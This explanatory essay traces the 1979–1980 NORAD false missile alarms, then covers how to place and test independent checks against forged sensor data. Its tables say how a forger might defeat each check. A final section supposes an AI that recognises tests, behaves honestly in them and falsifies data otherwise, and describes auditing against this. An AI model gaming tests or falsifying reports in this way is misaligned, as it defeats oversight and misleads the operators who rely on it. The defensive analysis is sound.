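The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that NORAD was testing its new computers in 1979 with software that simulated an attack, and that the simulated data somehow reached the live warning display. It calls the story that a tape caused the false warning a distortion. In March 1980, after a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, reported that repeated tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error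 or both (Hartinger, 1980).

If a technician had picked up the wrong tape, better labels and training might have been enough to prevent another alarm. But an unexplained route between the test software and the live display called for physically separating the two. Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but officials had refused for lack of funds.

### Stray twos in June 1980

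The error behind the alarms of June 1980 entered after NORAD's computers had finished their analysis. A device called a multiplexer put the results into messages for the other command posts. To test the lines, it continuously sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty component began replacing some zeros with twos.

On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. A longer alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, when the display showed two missiles launched from submarines. The number soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff said they had no sign of any launch. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, less than two minutes after the alarm began.

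The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, reports that SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles six minutes after the alarm began. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 submarine-launched missiles, then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data was wrong, because the sensors had detected no missiles, the events did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different information. In a real attack, satellites should detect the launches several minutes before the northern radars pick up the land-based missiles.

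SAC's display attributed the 2,020 missiles to the northern radars, which sent their data only to NORAD. SAC therefore could not check the radars directly, but its direct readout from the satellites showed no launches. A direct readout of one sensor can expose a false report attributed to another if both would have detected a real event.

The missile counts described above for 3 June were also suspicious because they all contained only zeros and twos. If every count from 1 to 9,999 were equally likely in a real attack, the chance of any one count having this pattern would be 15 in 9,999.

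NORAD's own display in Colorado received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles. Its staff could therefore tell SAC that the sensors had detected no attack, which helped operators dismiss the warning, but they could not see that NORAD's own equipment was sending it.

### Ending the alarm

It took 32 minutes to end the conference on 3 June, even though officers had recognised the error much sooner. The Pentagon's duty officer had called the threat assessment conference partly to close the incident and ensure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference automatically triggered other procedures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off in response, after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours. The president's airborne command post had taxied into position for take-off, but the senior watch officer at the Pentagon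 held it there, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated.

NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false missiles reappeared. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and seconds later the reserve centre's display showed 2,020. NORAD had added software to catch a repeat of the error, but it failed. The bomber crews started their engines again, although NORAD quickly reported that it had no confidence in the warning. The president's airborne command post did not move this time, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

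Investigators traced both alarms to a 46-cent integrated circuit, but they were not fully certain it was the cause. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again.

### When Brzezinski's telephone rang

A famous story about these alarms may have the wrong date. According to Gates, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when Odom called a third time to say other warning systems had detected no launches.

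Gates attributes the alarm to an exercise tape, and historians have usually dated the call to 9 November 1979. But other accounts put the November alarm at about 8:50 in the morning. The June alarm fits the story better. It began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and the displays showed 200 missiles from submarines and 2,020 from land, a total close to Gates's 2,200. Odom also monitored the conference call that night and described it as "eerie".

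June 1980 therefore seems more likely, but Gates was retelling a story he had heard from Brzezinski, and either man could have combined details from two alarms.

### What the military changed

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) and the senators' report describe the changes that followed. The table shows what each change could catch and what someone forging a warning might still do despite it.

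| Change | What it could catch or prevent | What a forger might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test site, costing $16 million | Test data leaking into the live system | Insert a simulated attack deliberately |
| Error-checking codes and tracing of each message | Accidental changes to a message | Recalculate the code and alter the tracing program |
| Display at NORAD of all outgoing messages | Warnings that NORAD did not intend to send | Change a message further down the line |
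| New format for line tests | Stray digits that look like missiles | Send a false warning in the real format |
| Comparison with direct sensor data | Warnings that no sensor supports | Falsify the direct data as well |

The error-checking code detects accidental changes to a digit. Unlike message authentication, it uses no secret key, so it offers little protection against forgery.

NORAD also switched temporarily to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. The command centres kept a secure telephone line open at all times so that staff could overrule a false display immediately. If someone sent a message in the format of a real warning, an alarm would sound at NORAD, and staff there could telephone the other centres to say that NORAD had not issued it.

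Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. The most important change came on 12 and 27 June, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commanders not to move forces or raise their readiness in response to computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. Under this rule, the bomber crews would have left their engines off on both 3 and 6 June.

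Under this rule, an attacker who blocked the direct data could delay the response to a real attack. The delay could be serious, since missiles from a submarine near the coast might arrive within minutes. Hart and Goldwater say that SAC's officer had to compare the two sets of data "under most conditions", which suggests that planners allowed for exceptions.

### Brown and Sagan on human safeguards

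Brown found the November alarm largely reassuring. He told Carter that the people involved had acted responsibly and that the system had let human judgement override a computer's mistake. The June alarms worried him more, and he described the situation as very serious. He still trusted what he called "human safeguards", and wrote on 13 June that there was no chance of anyone taking an irretrievable action because of a false warning. He also warned Carter that another malfunction might cause another false alert.

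Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. They wrote that starting the bombers' engines was a prudent way to help the aircraft survive an attack. GAO, however, said the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, criticised this optimism in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the alarms could have ended much worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. He saw them as symptoms of deeper problems in the command system's design. Officials who blamed a cheap chip or a careless technician could ignore those problems and persuade themselves that the system was foolproof.

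Sagan makes the stronger argument about how much the record proves. Between October 1979 and June 1980, American officers correctly resolved all five alarms that lasted long enough to act on, including the Soviet training launches in March. Even if those alarms were a random sample, five successes out of five would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45%. The true rate was probably far lower, since officers had also handled many minor alarms without trouble. But none of the five alarms happened during a crisis, when officers might have judged the same displays differently.

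Brown was right that people recognised the errors, but his phrase "human safeguards" gives them too much of the credit. They could recognise the errors because the system's designers had given them direct data from the satellites and Pave Paws. If every sensor had reported only through NORAD, officers at SAC would have had little except the telephone to find out that the November attack was simulated.

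Both men's arguments also concern American decisions, but part of the danger was how the Soviet Union might respond. Soviet radars might have detected the fighters and airborne command posts taking off, and this genuine data could have looked like preparation for an attack. When journalists asked whether a false alert could set off such a chain reaction, an American defence official would not rule it out, and said only that he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

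### How a deliberate attack would differ

The June 1980 fault was an accident, so nothing suppressed the evidence against the warning. The faulty component produced random numbers, and NORAD's staff were free to tell SAC the truth. Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD briefing paper, lists different displays at different times as a feature common to the May and June alarms. An intruder who controlled the same multiplexer could have sent every command post the same plausible count, with events in the right order. That would have removed two of the three clues that Hart and Goldwater describe. The satellites' direct data would still have contradicted the warning, unless the intruder could falsify that too.

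The November alarm was closer to a forgery, because people had designed the simulated attack to be realistic. But nobody had tried to make the satellite and radar displays match it, so the 60 seconds officers took to notice the first inconsistencies is a poor guide to how long they would need if an intruder had falsified those displays too.

A forger could also send several false alarms before a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the command posts had recognised the June data as false, and asked whether controllers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 cannot settle either question, because no attack followed them.

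## Where to place checks and how to test them

A program that compares readings from three sensors is no help if it runs on a computer that an intruder controls. Whether a check works also depends on where it gets its data and how its result reaches the person who has to act.

### The placement rule

A cross-check must use data taken from each source before it passes through any component the sources share, and the result must reach the decision-maker by a path that component does not control.

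In the example of the false aircraft, suppose each of the three sensors has its own cable to the fusion node. Comparing their reports inside the node would break both parts of the rule, so a technician might install a small computer that receives a copy of each sensor's reports before they enter the node. The computer finds that neither Radar B nor the camera has detected the aircraft, and sends a warning. If the warning goes through the node to the operator's ordinary screen, the forger can delete it. A warning lamp with its own cable would avoid this.

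The forger might cut that cable, so the absence of a warning should not be taken to mean there is no conflict. The small computer can send a signed "no conflict" message every ten seconds, and the lamp can light whenever one fails to arrive.

The Joint Chiefs' 1980 order applied the same principle to one component, NORAD's computers, by requiring direct sensor data before commanders moved forces. A designer has to apply it to every component that two or more sources share on the dependency map, including administrator accounts and update servers.

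### Five ways to bypass the node

A direct readout is the simplest option. It needs a second cable from the sensor, a separate screen and someone who can interpret it. The operator can check it within seconds. Its main weakness is that the staff of a command post with forty radars can't watch forty extra screens, so the designer has to choose a few sensors for direct readouts, covering the places where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

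A one-way tap copies a sensor's raw signal before any shared software processes it. The copy travels over a link that physically cannot carry data back, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An intruder who takes over the monitoring computer therefore can't use the tap to reach the sensor.

Control Global's *False process sensor data can be catastrophic but are not adequately addressed* (2024) describes a tap at a large factory. Engineers collected the electrical currents from the sensors on a separate network and compared them with the readings on the plant's Windows displays. More than half of the sensors were not working or were out of calibration, which the displays had not shown. The account comes from a consultant who specialises in this problem, and it doesn't name the factory or say how many sensors it had. Still, it suggests that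 a tap may pay for itself by finding ordinary faults, which makes it easier to justify than a device that only detects forgery and may find none for years.

Radars are harder to tap because they produce far more data. A receiver that takes 10 million 4-byte samples a second produces 144 gigabytes an hour. The site could keep only the last ten minutes, which takes 24 gigabytes, and save a permanent copy when someone questions a track. A tap also can't expose a false signal that enters through the antenna.

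A second fusion node, with its own links to the sensors and its own software, can automatically compare its tracks with the first node's. The second node is expensive to build and maintain, and even uncompromised nodes will sometimes produce different tracks. If they differ on 1% of 300 tracks, operators will see about three discrepancies at any moment. Separately written programs can also contain the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found.

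A simpler version checks only the tracks that someone proposes to act on. It calculates what each sensor should have reported if the track were real, then searches the sensors' own reports for a match. It needs much less software than a full node, so people can inspect it more thoroughly.

A voice call to the radar site is easy to make but may take a minute. The crew must read from the radar's own equipment, because a screen fed by the node would show the same forged data. The operator should ask an open question, such as what the crew can see between north and east, because a tired crew member who is asked about an aircraft at 15 km may simply agree that it is there. Software can now imitate a familiar voice, so the two sites also need code words on paper.

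Human observers are useful because what they see doesn't pass through a network. The eye can distinguish details of roughly one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree). At 15 km, a 35-metre airliner seen from the side spans about 8 arcminutes, and a fighter with a 10-metre wingspan seen head-on spans about 2. An observer told where to look might therefore find either aircraft in a clear sky, but cloud or darkness can make that impossible. Observers are better suited to slower decisions, such as whether to board a ship.

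### Challenging the sensor

In all these methods, the defender waits for data and then compares it. A defender can also change something at random and see whether the readings respond.

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli developed this idea, now called physical watermarking, for industrial plants in *Secure Control against Replay Attacks* (2009). A controller adds small random changes to its commands, and genuine sensor readings should reflect them. A replayed recording reflects the random changes from when it was made, so it doesn't match the current ones.

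In a simple case, each random change w should alter the next reading by the same amount, and the reading also contains noise with variance σ². The controller knows w and allows for it, so the residual has variance σ². If an attacker replays an old recording, the reading contains the response to an old random change, w′. The residual then includes w′ − w as well as the noise, and its variance becomes

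σ² + 2W,

where W is the variance of the random changes.

If the random changes are as large as the noise, the variance triples during a replay. A test that uses twenty independent readings and has a 5% false alarm rate would then detect the replay about 96% of the time. If the changes are half as large, it would detect the replay only about 40% of the time. Larger changes make replays easier to detect but disturb the plant more. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) treats this trade-off as an optimisation problem and gives a procedure for plants whose exact behaviour the designer does not know. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) uses random time delays in the feedback instead of added noise, and judges the method by both its detection rate and the loss of control performance. *Physical Watermarking for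 Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) examines how the time between readings affects detection on a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors.

An operator can easily test a surveillance camera by shifting its aim by one of 16 small offsets, chosen at random, and checking that the picture moves to match. A forger who doesn't know the offset has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing it, and a 1 in 4,096 chance of guessing three in a row. A radar can stop transmitting at random moments. Genuine echoes should then disappear, but a careless forger's false signal may continue.

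The challenge must reach the sensor by a route that the forger cannot read. If the command to move the camera passes through a compromised fusion node, the forger can shift the false picture to match. Even a secret challenge shows only that the data is live, so a forger who inserts an aircraft into the live picture and moves it with the background will pass the check. The method also requires a sensor with something that can be changed, which rules out a fixed receiver that only listens.

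### What each check exposes

The table applies these checks to the invented aircraft. The forger enters at only one of four points: Radar A's software, a gateway that carries all three sensors' data, the fusion node, or the display software on every ordinary console. A forger who enters at the display only adds a symbol to the map. Every check except the residual test has its own route to the operator.

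| Check | Sensor | Datalink | Fusion node | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual test inside the node | Exposes | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Direct readout of the camera | Exposes | Exposes | Partly | Exposes |
| Raw-signal tap at Radar A | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes |
| Second fusion node | Misses | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes |
| Voice call to Radar A's crew | Misses | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes |
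| Human observer | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Random challenge to a sensor | Partly | Partly | Partly | Misses |

The camera is rated only "partly" against the fusion node because the node may control where the camera points. The second node misses the forgery at Radar A because both nodes receive the same false report and may produce the same result. The observer depends on the weather. The challenge exposes recorded data but not edited live data.

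The tap would rate only "partly" in the first column if the forger sent false signals to Radar A's antenna. The residual test can also fail in that column if the forger shifts a real aircraft's reported position along the camera's line of sight instead of inventing an aircraft.

The residual test and the voice call take little effort and together cover all four columns, so they work well against an intruder with one entry point. An intruder who controls both Radar A's software and the node defeats both checks, because the node hides the disagreement and the radar crew sincerely confirm the false report. The camera's direct readout would still expose the aircraft if the camera's own crew could aim it. An auditor should therefore repeat the exercise for every pair of entry points that one intruder could plausibly reach.

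The second node is more useful against a hidden aircraft than it appears from the table, because it compares the whole sky even when no one suspects a problem.

### How independent checks lose their independence

A check may satisfy the placement rule when engineers install it and break the rule five years later, without anyone deciding to weaken it.

For example, a site may replace an old copper telephone line with internet telephony to save money, and calls then travel through the same switches as the sensor data. An intruder on that network may be able to falsify the call too, which would remove most of the confidence that a call added in the earlier calculation.

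The Pentagon is moving telephone service onto its data networks. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's operational test office, describes the installation of an office telephone system on the main unclassified network. For command and control calls, the Pentagon has chosen an internet telephone service on its secret network. An auditor can therefore no longer assume that a telephone bypasses the data network, though neither choice is wrong in itself. The report also warns that shared cloud technology has concentrated the cyber risks of several missions on the same infrastructure.

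Software can converge in the same way. Two vendors who once wrote their own code for processing radar echoes may both adopt the same free library. The purchaser can require a list of software components from each vendor and compare the lists after every update.

An AI assistant may join two channels that engineers deliberately separated. Suppose an operator has too much to read, so the command post installs a model that summarises both the node's tracks and the radar crew's messages. The cables are still separate, but the operator now reads a single summary. If the model leaves out the crew's objection, the second channel no longer serves as a check on the first.

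Using a different company's model for each channel helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

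Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked wrong answers correct when those answers matched their own. An AI that checks another AI's summary of what is in the sky could fail in the same way.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although some of the questions may have appeared in the models' training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such findings depend on the baseline. If some questions are hard, two models will fail on the same ones even if nothing deeper connects them.

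That objection matters less to someone who relies on the agreement than to someone who wants to explain it. If haze makes an aircraft hard to recognise, and both models fail whenever there is haze, the operator gets two matching wrong answers whatever the reason. Suppose each model is wrong 5% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be wrong 0.25% of the time. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both will be wrong about 2.6% of the time, roughly ten times as often. The correlation for radar and camera data could differ from that for exam questions, so the designer has to measure it on the system's own data.

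Independent checks can also stop working. Before the 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England, the gauge on a petrol tank had stuck. A separate switch that should have sounded a final alarm and stopped the flow did not register the rising petrol either. According to Control Global, the way the switch was designed, installed and maintained gave a false sense of security. The fire spread to more than 20 tanks and injured over 40 people.

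Engineers can find many of these problems with a crude yearly exercise in which they disconnect the fusion node and the main network in a controlled setting and see which supposedly independent checks still work. If the telephone goes dead, for example, it depended on one of them. The exercise won't reveal shared libraries or administrator accounts, so engineers still need the dependency map.

### False alarms and the time to decide

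Operators will learn to ignore a check that raises too many false alarms, like the permanently red warning light in GAO's report. Suppose a site handles 2,000 tracks a day and a comparison wrongly flags 1% of them. Operators will investigate 20 false alarms a day, or 7,300 a year. If a real forgery occurs once a year, even a diligent operator will have come to expect every alarm to be false.

Reserving the most demanding checks for tracks that someone is about to act on greatly reduces the number of false alarms. With five such tracks a day, the same 1% error rate produces one false alarm every 20 days, which leaves time to examine each one carefully. Less demanding automatic comparisons can still run on every track and store their results for later review.

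A check may take longer than the decision allows. The false aircraft appears 15 km from Radar A and approaches at 200 metres per second. If the defenders must fire before it comes within 6 km, they have 45 seconds. A glance at a direct readout may take 5 seconds, a random challenge 15 and a call to the radar site 60, so the call would take too long. If the aircraft first appears at 100 km, they have nearly eight minutes and can use all three.

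Checks can start when a track first appears instead of when a commander asks for permission to fire, and the only drawback is the effort. Running them at the same time instead of one after another also cuts the total time, from 80 seconds to 60 in this example.

When the remaining time is short, someone has to weigh the danger of a wrong shot against the danger of waiting. Let f be the chance that the information is false, d the chance that the check would reveal this, W the harm from acting on false information, and D the expected harm from delay if the information is true. Leaving aside the check's own false alarms, waiting is worthwhile if

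f × d × W > (1 − f) × D.

Suppose a screen labels an approaching aircraft as hostile, but there is a 1% chance that it is an airliner with 300 people aboard. A check would reveal the mistake 90% of the time, so waiting for the result saves 2.7 lives on average. If the aircraft is hostile, waiting gives it an extra 2% chance of reaching a target where it would kill 100 people, which loses about 2 lives on average. The operator should therefore wait, but not if the extra chance is 5%, because waiting would then lose about 5 lives.

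Commanders can use this calculation in planning to identify which situations call for a faster check or an earlier warning, and which decisions should wait for independent confirmation. Its inputs are uncertain, and nobody will do it with 45 seconds left. Planners can also look for reversible actions that allow more time, such as sending a fighter to look at the aircraft.

### Testing in an isolated copy

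The only way to find out whether the checks and the people work together is to give them false data. Testers should do this in a copy of the system with no physical connection to the live one, so that the false data can't reach live displays the way NORAD's test data did in 1979.

The copy should run the same software as the real system and receive recordings of ordinary sensor data. Testers then introduce harmless false data at one entry point at a time: a radar's output, a link, the node's track list and the display. Some trials should hide or relabel an aircraft instead of inventing one. The operators agree to take part but do not know whether or when false data will appear during a given shift.

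The testers have to be able to identify the false data so that they can remove it afterwards and show that none has escaped. A visible label would let the operators and the software recognize it during the test. A sealed list of the false records on a separate computer is safer, and that computer can also search anything that leaves the test site for them.

For each trial, the testers should record whether a check raised an alarm, whether the operator noticed it, and whether the operator acted in time. The system needs better equipment if the check raised no alarm, and may need a shorter procedure if the operator acted too late. The testers also need to run shifts without false data to measure how often operators reject real data.

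*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* offers a useful model for the automated part of the test. It compared simulated scenes without an attack to versions of the same scenes with randomly varied attacks. Nothing else changed, so any difference in the result could be attributed to the false data. The method identified compromised participants with nearly 90% accuracy. A military test could replay the same recorded hour with and without a forgery, but it would need a different crew for each version.

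### What Pentagon testers can and cannot try

The Pentagon already tests some of this through DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program, which supported more than 70 events in fiscal year 2025. In many of them, friendly hackers called red teams played the enemy. Some events focused on the datalinks used by military and civil aircraft. Nine other missions tested whether intruders could enter secure buildings and reach the computers inside, which matters for any check that relies on a separate cable or a locked room.

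DOT&E assessed the survivability of 12 systems that year and judged 6 survivable, 2 partly survivable and 4 not survivable, mainly because of vulnerability to cyberattack. It also reported that relatively simple cyberattacks over radio had caused critical disruptions to missions two years earlier. The published summaries don't report how often operators believed a forged track.

According to the 2025 report, commanders were cautious about injecting effects that might interfere with training, although they allowed controlled effects with a low impact. The office uses separate ranges for threats that may be unsuitable for working networks, and it suggests using digital copies of some cyber units' systems so that the originals can stay in service. Tests that simulate a convincing false attack should be run in the same kind of separate environment.

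Test ranges also have tools for inserting virtual threats into live tests, and DOT&E wants the services to improve them. These tools could supply the false data for the trials described here. They are also existing entry points for fabricated data, so an auditor should put them on the dependency map and check what keeps them from reaching an operational system.

Encouragingly, Navy ships reported more cyber incidents when red teams attacked them. The office attributes this to specialist defenders on board and to the responses they had prepared and shared beforehand. An operator who sees conflicting data on two screens will probably also do better with a written first step than with general advice to be vigilant.

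However, a clean test result is reliable only if the test was adequate. The office judged testing adequate for 16 of the 26 systems it evaluated, partly adequate for 6 and inadequate for 4. The limitations it listed included networks that testers were not allowed to attack and test versions that differed from the equipment in service. In its report on the 2022 fiscal year, DOT&E had already said that shortages of staff and resources limited its ability to test against red teams that imitate hostile states.

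The staff cuts of May 2025 have made this worse. The order was to cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and the number had recovered only to 45 by September, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff reported gaps in their expertise on electronic warfare, which includes false radar signals. The office's list covered only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast routes for buying weapons.

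Outsiders may also find it harder to learn from past tests. On 30 July 2026, the Pentagon restricted access to 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports. It said adversaries could use AI to assemble scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). That worry is reasonable, but designers outside the government lose access to the same information. The watchdog group POGO found on 17 August that the files were still on the Pentagon's website without links to them, and published copies.

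### How many trials are enough

Suppose operators catch every forgery in 30 trials. If the true miss rate is m and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − m)³⁰. This falls to 5% when m is 9.5%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 10%. The table gives the corresponding upper limits for longer tests and for tests with one miss.

| Trials | Upper limit with no misses | Upper limit with one miss |
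|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a miss. Showing this separately for each of the four entry points takes about 1,200. A single crew tested with one forgery a day would need more than three years to complete them, and would become unusually suspicious during the testing.

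Using several crews is faster, but trials with the same crew are not fully independent, since a crew that misses one forgery may well miss the next. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (k − 1)ρ,

where k is the number of trials per crew and ρ is the correlation between results from the same crew. With ten crews, 30 trials each and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 trials are worth only about 77 independent ones. The upper limit is then nearly 4%, not 1%. Thirty crews with ten trials each would be better, because the same 300 trials would be worth about 158.

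Automated checks are much easier to test, because a computer can run thousands of forgeries through them overnight. It makes sense to run the large tests on computers and reserve crews for cases where human judgement matters.

### Forgers who choose their moment

Even 300 perfect trials measure only how well the system handles the forgeries that testers chose. Suppose there are 20 kinds of forgery, and the system always catches 19 of them but never catches the last. A forger who knows which kind it misses will succeed every time. But testers who pick a kind at random for each trial will see the system miss only 5% of forgeries on average, and they have a 21% chance of never trying that kind in 30 trials.

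A real forger would look for that weakness, perhaps with captured equipment or a copy of the software. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* similarly argues that attackers who adapt to the defences on individual vehicles and sensors will get past them.

Testers should include a red team that can see how the checks respond and keep trying for weeks. Its job is to find the worst case, so the report should state the worst result separately from any average. The time the team needed to find its first undetected forgery is also useful, because it roughly indicates how much work an enemy would face. Once engineers have fixed that weakness, the team has to start again, since a repair can open another gap.

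A red team that finds nothing is only modestly reassuring, because it may have lacked the time, or an idea that a better-funded opponent would have had.

### When an AI recognises the test

A fixed program usually can't distinguish a test from real work, but a program can be written to detect tests. In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests from clues such as steering wheel position. The software switched on full pollution controls only during tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

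An AI at the fusion node might learn to do this without being programmed to. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use far better than chance, though less well than people could. Models have improved considerably since then, so a designer should assume that a current one may notice when a scenario looks artificial.

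Suppose an AI would falsify data on 10% of the occasions when it believed nobody was testing it, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves honestly in them. It would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsifying data in any one test, and a 74% chance of getting through 300 tests without doing so. The testers would conclude that the rate is below 1%, when in real use it would be 10%.

Testers can make a test harder for the AI to recognize by building scenarios from recordings of real shifts, running the isolated copy for weeks without any forgery, and keeping the test schedule out of every mailbox and calendar the AI can read. But they can never be certain that they have removed every clue.

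Auditing real operations avoids much of the problem, because there is no artificial scenario for the AI to recognise. Each day, an auditor picks tracks at random from the live system and compares them with the logs at the sensor sites, which the AI cannot alter. The auditor must choose the tracks after the AI has produced them, so that the AI can't behave better on the ones under review. If the AI falsifies one track in 1,000, an audit of 3,000 tracks has about a 95% chance of including at least one falsified track.

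Such an audit usually finds falsified data too late to prevent a decision based on it, and may never find an isolated false track produced in a crisis. To catch that track, the operator needs an independent reading before anyone fires.
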